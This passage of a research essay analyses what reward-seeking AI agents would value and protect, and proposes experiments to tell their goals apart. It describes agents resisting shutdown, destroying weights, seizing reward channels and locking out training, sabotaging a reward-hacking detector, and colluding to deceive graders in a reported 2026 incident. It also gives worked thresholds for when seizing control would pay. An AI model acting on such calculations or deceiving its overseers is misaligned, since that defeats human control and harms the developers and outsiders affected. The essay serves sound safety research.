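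An agent that wants to stop isn't necessarily safe. It might misbehave to make developers shut it down. If they restarted it every time, it would have a reason to make the next shutdown permanent, for example by destroying its own weights.

### What each agent would guard

So far, we have assumed that an interruption ends everything the agent values. Whether a real interruption does so depends on which reading of reward the agent's goal involves. In the examples below, the agent earns 0.7 per step out of a maximum of 1 and cares about the long run.

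| What the developers plan | Own reward | Any reward | The number in its present register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the agent with a system that earns 0.9, recorded in the same register | Resists | Welcomes | Welcomes |
| Move the agent's reward to new hardware and erase the old register | Doesn't mind | Doesn't mind | Resists |
| Give the agent's electricity to two learners elsewhere that earn 0.5 each | Resists | Welcomes | Resists |
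| End all training and leave a 1 in the register | Resists | Resists | Welcomes |

An own-reward agent protects both the reward channel and its own position as the recipient of the rewards. A working channel has no value to the agent if a successor receives the rewards, unless the agent counts the successor as itself.

An any-reward agent has less reason to guard any particular channel. If 1,000 learners each receive 1 per step, losing its own channel reduces the total by only 0.1%. In a power shortage, it would shut itself down to keep the two other learners running, because they receive 1.0 in total and it receives 0.7. But this wouldn't make it safer. It can raise the total by adding learners, so it has a use for more energy and computers even when nothing threatens its reward. The own-reward agent can never receive more than 1 per step, so its return can't exceed 100.

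A register agent protects the hardware that holds its register, so the risk h that matters to it is the risk to that hardware. The agent itself doesn't need to survive, and it would let another system replace it if that system would protect the register better. It may also need to protect the register from the reward channel. Once the register holds the highest possible number, the next reward that the training software writes there can only lower it, so the agent has a reason to cut the connection. An agent that values reward as an update needs the connection to stay open. If developers caught an agent filling its register and then locking out the training software, they would have good evidence that it valued the number in the register.

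### Seizing the machine

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes how an agent might come to want the machine that records its rewards. Developers train one powerful neural network, called Alex, on many kinds of difficult tasks, with human feedback as the reward. When they later find that an action they rewarded was harmful, they lower its reward and repeat the update. This teaches Alex to aim for the reward that stands after all corrections.

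Most of the time, that gives Alex a reason to behave well, since a later inspection may uncover what the first grader missed. But it also gives Alex a reason to accept a low score now if it can change the score later. Suppose honest work earns 0.8. Hiding a fault earns 1 at first, but there is a 30% chance that someone will discover it and change the score to 0. Seizing the machine earns 0 at first, but gives Alex a 90% chance of changing the score to 1.

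| Action | First score | Expected final score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hiding the fault | 1 | 0.7 |
| Seizing the machine | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that cared only about the first score would hide the fault. One that cared about the final score would work honestly until it had at least an 80% chance of seizing the machine, and would then try to seize it. Redwood Research warns of a related effect, in which training that penalises the misbehaviour developers notice may favour agents that are more patient and better at hiding their motives.

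One objection is that the scenario is circular, because changing a score attracts Alex only if Alex already values reward. If it had learned to value something that usually earns reward, such as people not getting hurt, it would gain nothing by changing the score. Cotra accepts that Alex needs some motive to change the score, but replies that this could be a desire for anything that follows from reward, such as having more copies of itself. Corrections to the reward push Alex towards caring about longer-term results, though these might still be the results its graders wanted.

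The objection therefore shows that not every capable agent would want this particular machine. An agent that wanted paperclips might seize factories and ignore the record of its scores. How much a reward-seeker would value the machine depends on the reading. A register agent has what it wants as soon as it can set the number and keep it there. An own-reward agent that values the update also needs the training software to read the new number, so it would have to keep that software running and stop developers from restoring an older copy of the weights. An any-reward agent would change every other agent's scores as well as its own.

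### A sealed room

An agent might have no motive to seize things if nothing outside a small space could affect its reward in time. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design an ideal agent around this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps but ends early if the operator opens the door to leave.

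Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter give a short argument that BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside:

1. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, it has already received all the reward for that episode.
4. So no change to the outside world could help it get more.

The agent must also believe that interfering outside has no effect on its reward. BoMAI learns a model of its world from experience, and a false model in which outside events do affect its reward could fit everything it has seen. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, therefore give it starting beliefs that limit how much information a model of the world can store. They prove that BoMAI's model will eventually be correct on this point,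 using a further assumption that they test in experiments. Since the result holds only eventually, it doesn't guarantee that BoMAI is harmless at the start.

BoMAI explores only by handing whole episodes over to a human mentor, who chooses its actions. It does this when it expects to learn enough from the episode. Otherwise, it takes the actions that its most probable model predicts will earn the most reward. It therefore doesn't deliberately run experiments of its own, such as holding a piece of paper in front of a camera, to find out where its reward comes from. The mentor takes over less and less often, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

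No computer could run BoMAI, but its designers hope that practical systems could use the same features. Inside the sealed room, the agent could still flatter or deceive the operator into typing a 1. In the essay on AI risk, Cohen suggests adding tripwires that end the episode if anything threatens the seal. An agent that tripped one with seven points still to earn in the episode would lose the chance to earn them.

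The first step of the argument is true of BoMAI because its designers wrote that goal into it, but a trained model in the same room might have another goal. An own-reward agent with a wide self could put something in its answers that would make later operators more generous. An any-reward agent would care about learners outside, who go on receiving reward after the door opens. A register agent would care what happened to the computer after the episode, since the number stays in its memory. Of these three kinds of reward-seeker, the room removes the motive to influence later events only from an own-reward agent with a narrow self.

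### Giving the agent what it wants

Developers could also make seizing the channel unnecessary. Redwood Research thinks many agents trained to score well would be satisfied with very little, and suggests giving them most of what they want for as long as they appear to cooperate. In one version, the agent gets close to the maximum reward for every task unless developers catch it undermining their control. A small bonus for good work gives it a reason to keep trying. The developers compute an update from this reward, but they don't have to use the updated weights in the model that does the work. Supporters compare the desire for reward to hunger, which doesn't usually make people dangerous but would lead most of them to lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

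To see what such a promise could achieve, take an own-reward agent that expects 0.7 from ordinary work. If it tries to seize the channel, it gets 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it tries when p is above 70%. Now the developers promise it 0.95 for cooperating. The agent believes them with probability q and expects 0 if they break the promise. It will try to seize the channel only if

p > 0.95q

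If q is 98%, p has to be above 93%. If q is below about 74%, the threshold for p falls below the original 70%, and replacing the ordinary reward with the promise makes matters worse.

How much the developers would have to pay depends on whose reward the agent values.

| What the agent values | What it would ask for | Can developers satisfy it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reward in this episode | A high reward for this task | Yes |
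| Reward for a wide self | High rewards for all its instances, including later ones | Only while its instances are few and it trusts the developers to keep paying |
| The total of all reward | As many well-rewarded learners as possible | No |
| The number in one register | The highest number there, and safe hardware | Mostly, though it would always like the hardware safer |
| The numbers in all registers of a kind | As many full registers as possible | No |

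The proposal best suits an own-reward agent with a narrow self. An any-reward agent that cares about the average would be easier to satisfy than one that cares about the total, since the developers could give every existing learner the maximum reward. But that could spoil the learners' training, because policy gradient methods can't learn from identical scores.

Even an agent whose goal is easy to satisfy may cause trouble once it has received its reward. It may put in less effort, because it can now gain only the bonus by working well. Its other goals may also start to determine what it does. If an agent mostly wants reward but also slightly wants long-term power, a guaranteed reward removes its main reason for working and leaves power as the main thing it can still pursue. Its restraint would then depend on fear of losing that reward. An agent that also wanted to be helpful would become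 more useful for the same reason.

An agent whose goals are easy to satisfy is also open to offers from others. Redwood Research points out that an outsider, or another AI, could promise the agent reward for helping to overthrow the developers, and could easily keep that promise. An own-reward agent doesn't need to control the reward channel itself, so it might support whoever it expects to control the channel next.

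The main objection to the proposal is that an agent might still find it safer to take control than to depend on people. Redwood Research expects this of sufficiently capable agents, particularly if they care about the long run, because people are unpredictable and might stop giving reward once they had built more powerful systems. To compare the two risks using the survival calculation, suppose the developers give a reward of 1 per step but have a 1% chance per step of stopping for good, while an agent in control would face only a 0.1% chance of interruption. If the agent tries to take control and fails, it gets nothing.

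| Horizon | Trusting the developers | Holding the channel | Chance of success needed to make seizing it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 50.3 | 91.0 | 55% |
| Ten steps | 9.2 | 9.5 | 96% |

Redwood Research is also somewhat sceptical that an agent that wants reward for a single episode would take over the world to get it. Giving such agents small tasks with separate rewards would keep their horizons short and discourage collusion. But the high threshold in the second row protects people only while agents are unsure of winning. If the ten-step agent were 99% sure of winning, it would seize the channel even for an expected gain of less than 0.3 points.

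## What experiments and incidents with current models show

Most experiments on reward-seeking test whether a model will act to raise its own score, which own-reward, any-reward and register agents would all normally do. A few studies and one large incident in July 2026 also involve scores outside the model's own episode, so they are better evidence of whose reward a model might value.

### Raising one's own score

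Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found that a model can go from small-scale cheating to rewriting its own reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained a model on a series of tasks with easily exploited graders. The first tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones rewarded more serious cheating. The researchers then gave the model a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to do. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%). A model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

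An edited reward function would also score later episodes, so the edits are consistent with an agent that values reward for a narrow self, reward for a wide self, or any reward at all. But an agent that firmly wanted reward in any of these senses would presumably have made the edit far more often than once in 700 attempts.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as writing poems and simple programs only to satisfy a flawed grader. Afterwards, the models preferred graders who knew less, and when they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave high rewards easily.

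Every kind of reward-seeker wants a lenient grader, because it raises the model's own score. A generous reward function is slightly more informative, because it may provide reward only in later episodes, when an agent that cares only about the current episode would gain nothing. However, the researchers gave the models examples to imitate and never rewarded them, so the models may have learned how a cheat behaves without coming to value reward.

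Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, did use reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories. They compared three arrangements:

- The model answers, and its reward is the measured quality of the answer.
- The model answers and then grades itself from 0 to 1, but its reward is still the measured quality.
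- The model answers and grades itself, and its grade is the reward.

On summaries, the models' self-grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The models overrated their summaries even without control over the reward, and that control added about 0.37. In the third arrangement, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 in the first arrangement. The models inflated their grades for film reviews much less, by about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the sums right.

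Africa and Ting prove that any agent that maximises such a reward does best by giving itself the top grade. But a model can learn to do this without having a goal. The researchers used REINFORCE, so a model that happened to write a 1 after its answer became more likely to do so again. REINFORCE could also explain the poor summaries, because a model learns almost nothing from policy gradients once nearly all its grades are the same.

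One way to distinguish a habit from a goal would be to tell the trained models that their grades no longer count and offer them reward for accurate grades instead. A model that valued its reward should start grading accurately, while a model with only the habit would keep writing 1.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct way to look for reward-seeking is to change a model's beliefs about what earns reward, as Højmark and colleagues do with their invented documents. They train two copies of a model. One copy reads that graders prefer a certain coding style and that another party, such as users or the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses the style, the measure is

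gap = R(grader likes it, other party dislikes it) − R(grader dislikes it, other party likes it)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents need to mention both parties because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early version whose documents mentioned only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

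Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little.

They then used documents about honesty, with a test in which a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that graders reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

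The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Redwood Research supplied a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to alter the files containing its tests. On short programming tasks, this version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, the gap was 15 points for the trained version and 2 for the original.

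This is better evidence of reward-seeking than a high score, because the documents described no way of cheating and the model had to act on a belief about its grader. But the measure counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. "Grader" also covers systems that score training, score tests or monitor a deployed model, so a model that wanted to be deployed could show the same gap as one that wanted reward.

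### The weakened detector

The best-known behaviour aimed beyond a model's own episode comes from another Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model documents about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks that allowed it to cheat. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model became misaligned on all the researchers' tests, including those for sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

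In the sabotage test, the researchers asked the model to help build a classifier for detecting reward hacking. In about 12% of attempts, the model deliberately tried to make the work less effective. Meinke takes this sabotage as mild evidence of a partly non-indexical goal, although a wide self would explain it at least as well.

An agent that wanted only the reward for its current episode would have written the best classifier it could, since nobody was going to apply the classifier to that episode and a grader would be most likely to reward good work. An any-reward agent would want the classifier to fail, and so would an agent that valued every register of a certain kind. An agent that valued one particular register would want the classifier to fail only if the training software was going to store later rewards in that register.

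The model might also have had no goal about reward. It had been trained on text about reward hacking and had then practised it thousands of times, so it may have learned to play a character who cheats, and who would plausibly protect other cheats. In the remaining 88% of attempts, the researchers did not see it try to sabotage the work. That is compatible with a weak goal, a goal that only some prompts bring out, or a role the model plays only sometimes.

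Because the researchers built this model to show what reward hacking leads to, the 12% is not an estimate of how often ordinary models would behave this way. Later studies suggest that the result depends on details of the training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the effect at the UK's AI Security Institute with training they could publish. In a discussion of their results, they agreed with a reader that misalignment was rare on all their tests except one and that the error bars were fairly wide. Another group found reward hacking without egregious misalignment when it used reinforcement learning alone.

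### Which self a model adopts

Knowing what models take themselves to be would help us decide between a wide self and an any-reward goal. Researchers from the *Artificial Self* project tested this and gave their results in a companion post, *Models differ in identity propensities*. They gave 13 models a short text at the start of the conversation that identified the model with one of six things: the present conversation, the weights, all instances running at once, the whole family of versions, a character, or the model together with its tools and memory. The model then rated, from 1 to 5, how it would feel about keeping that identity or switching to each of the others.

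Models usually gave the top rating to the identity they had been assigned, doing so in 75% to 96% of trials depending on the identity. But when the text gave them only a name and called them an AI assistant, they favored switching to another identity in 84% of trials. Given only that minimal description, 11 of the 13 models rated the character identity highest, with an average rating of 4.1.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were exceptions. GPT-5.2 never chose to remain "all instances running at once" when given that identity, and when given no identity to start with, it was unusually favourable to being a single conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the model family 4.4 and the weights only 2.6.

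If a reward-seeker identified with a character, its wide self would be bounded by that character rather than by its weights. It would count a later model's reward as its own if that model had the same character, even if training had changed every weight. It would not count the reward of an instance that shared its weights but was playing a villain for a user. It might accept being replaced, as long as its successor had the same character and kept receiving reward.

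The results also suggest that developers could use a paragraph of text to broaden or narrow what an agent counts as itself. The same reward-seeker might then care about reward for one episode in one product and for millions of instances in another. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling a model to adopt a different identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

But a high rating for an identity doesn't show that a model would give up reward for the other instances that the identity includes. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so the ratings may partly reflect that training. Stability may be weak evidence too, since a model may keep an identity mainly because somebody assigned it. In an earlier round with 15 models, an identity full of contradictions got an average rating of −1.72 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the weights and the character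 each got about 0.6. But *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* then tested contradictory versions of all the natural identities and found that these can be stable too.

### Agents that helped each other cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of computer security tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how their scorer worked. They seemed less interested in finding the answers, since many were already confident that their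 own task was impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way.

The agents believed that a second AI would read a record of their actions and fail them if they had cheated. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents still put a lot of work into deceiving this imaginary reader. Like the o3 models that had read invented documents, they acted on what they believed about the grader, whether or not it was true.

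Every kind of reward-seeker has a reason to deceive its scorer, but cooperation between agents is harder to explain. METR found that agents took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help other agents. Alex Mallen told Gizmodo that the degree of altruism surprised him and that he would not have expected it a year earlier. An agent that values only its own reward, and doesn't count other agents as part of itself, has no reason to make its own failure more likely, and it can't use the results if the experiment ends its run.

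However, many of these agents had little left to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget, and one told an agent that it would lose no scoring value by volunteering because it had already seen evidence that would disqualify it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and the experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 3. It will volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 0.02/3, or about 0.7%, of its own. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would need to value it at about 17%. Weak goodwill, or a habit of doing what other agents ask, would be enough for the first agent to volunteer.

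Either a wide self or an any-reward goal would explain the volunteering. According to the version of the report published by Redwood Research, about 95% of the agents involved were instances of one research model and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that identified with its weights should have favoured agents running on the same model, while an any-reward agent should have helped both equally. If the agents could tell which model they were dealing with, comparing how often they helped agents on the same model and on the other model would be more informative than the total amount of help.

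Training may have produced the cooperation without giving the agents a goal about each other's reward. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with others in certain cases. They may have kept the habit when they no longer shared a score. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope but were generally inclined to help their peers.

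The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long. These AI readers often made mistakes. They were also instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators worried that the model adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about too readily. Claims about those agents' motives therefore need more caution than the counts of agents and messages.

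### Four trades that would separate the goals

Llama's own reward, the total of all reward and the number in the register all rise by 0.8 when Llama raises its self-grade from 0.2 to 1. They also rise together when a model picks a lenient grader or breaks a promise to finish a task. An experiment can show which of these three a model values only if the model must give up some of one to get more of another.

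Suppose researchers extend the earlier choice about passing on a bonus to four separate trades. In each, the model gives up 1 point of its own real score, and in return one of these things happens:

- **Another instance:** An instance with the same weights gets 3 points of reward in a separate episode.
- **Unrelated model:** Another developer's model gets 3 points of reward.
- **Displayed score:** The model's screen shows a score that is 3 points higher, but training doesn't use this score.
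- **Old register:** Training has moved to a new register, and the number in the old one goes up by 3.

If each recipient's reward has its own register, all the registers are of the same physical kind, and the displayed score is stored elsewhere, the goals would produce six different patterns.

| What the model values | Another instance | Unrelated model | Displayed score | Old register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
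| Its own reward in this episode, as an update | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Its own reward in this episode, as an input | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Reward for all instances with its weights | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Any reward | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| The number in the old register | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Numbers in all registers of that kind | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

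A model that simply wants to do its task well would also refuse all four trades if losing a point meant doing worse work. Researchers should therefore first check that the model cares about reward, for instance by using invented documents about graders. They could also check this with an honest test that offers the model control of its own reward.

Researchers could rule out ordinary generosity by repeating the second trade with points that the other developer displays but never uses for training. A model that values reward has no reason to make that trade, while a model that just likes giving others points might.

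The third trade needs a score that carries no information about the quality of the work. Otherwise, a helpful model might raise the score thinking this would improve its answer. The model must also know what the score is for, as a transcript selected by Højmark and colleagues shows. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user's request. It may have been pursuing a good score from any grader it could see, or it may have assumed that this grader's score would be used in training. Telling the model that the grader's score isn't used in training would help to separate these explanations.

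The fourth trade is the hardest to set up, because language models don't normally see where the training software keeps their rewards. Researchers could use files in a sandbox as registers and let the model read the program that uses them to train it. They should also change which file training uses from one trial to the next. This would distinguish a model that values the number used in training, which would follow the switch, from one that has only learned to write to a certain file and would keep choosing it. Refusals would be unsurprising, because a model could understand the program perfectly and still not have a goal about registers.

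### When the model doubts the offer

All these predictions assume that the model believes what it has been told. If it gives a probability q to the researchers' keeping their promise, the condition for repaying a helper gains one more factor. With b as the promised payment, c as the points the model gives up and w as the weight it gives the recipient's reward, it accepts if

q × w × b > c

A model that refuses a trade that would benefit another instance may therefore have a narrow self, or it may just doubt that the other instance exists. Researchers can estimate q by offering the same kind of trade within the model's own episode, where w is 1. If c is 1 and the model starts to accept when the later benefit exceeds 2, its q is about 0.5. If it starts to accept trades that benefit another instance when b exceeds 5, its w for that instance is 1/(0.5 × 5), or 0.4. If it accepts trades that benefit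 an unrelated model only when b exceeds 20, its w for that model is 0.1. This calculation assumes that the model trusts all three promises equally, which researchers would also have to check.

Doubt can also lead an agent to accept a trade it would otherwise refuse. In the third trade, an agent that values reward as an update might suspect that training secretly uses the displayed score. If it thinks this is 40% likely, 3 displayed points are worth 1.2 to it, so it accepts and looks like an agent that values reward as an input. If the trade offered 1.5 displayed points, it would accept only if it thought this was more than 67% likely. The fourth trade has the same problem if the agent suspects that the old register still matters.

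Test awareness is a different problem, because a model can fully believe the offer and still suspect that someone is judging its choice. When Højmark and colleagues described conflicting preferences in the prompt, some models recognised that they were being tested. One sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap.

An own-reward agent could reason the same way about the second trade. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator will give it 4 extra points for generosity, it expects 1.2 points in return for the 1 it gives up to benefit the unrelated model. It will make the trade, and the researchers may mistake it for an any-reward agent.

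Researchers could also train one copy of the model on invented documents saying that evaluators reward generosity, and another on invented documents saying that they reward keeping one's points. An own-reward agent should do whatever its documents say evaluators reward. An any-reward agent should pay in both cases if the payment is large enough. For instance, paying still raises total reward by 15 if the payment is 20 and the evaluator's penalty is 4.

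This method has its own weaknesses. Training on the documents produces a new model, which may differ from the original in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they found that models could recall the new beliefs when asked but sometimes failed to use them in complex tasks. The researchers are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has planted a belief and hide how they would otherwise act. If a model's choices don't change with the documents, it may not care about reward, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs.

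Models tend to accept what a prompt tells them they are, so researchers should run the first trade without telling the model what it is, then with a text that identifies it with its weights, and then with one that identifies it with the current conversation. If the model pays other instances only when the text identifies it with its weights, the experiment shows what a model with that identity would do, which may differ from what it does by default.

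Finally, a model may behave differently in a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that tests on individual agents can't be used to predict how a larger swarm would develop. In the July incident, some agents gave up their own chances after others pressed them to. Researchers could therefore run the first two trades both with and without a message from the recipient asking for the points. None of the six goals depends on being asked, so a model that made the trade only after such a message would probably be responding to the request.
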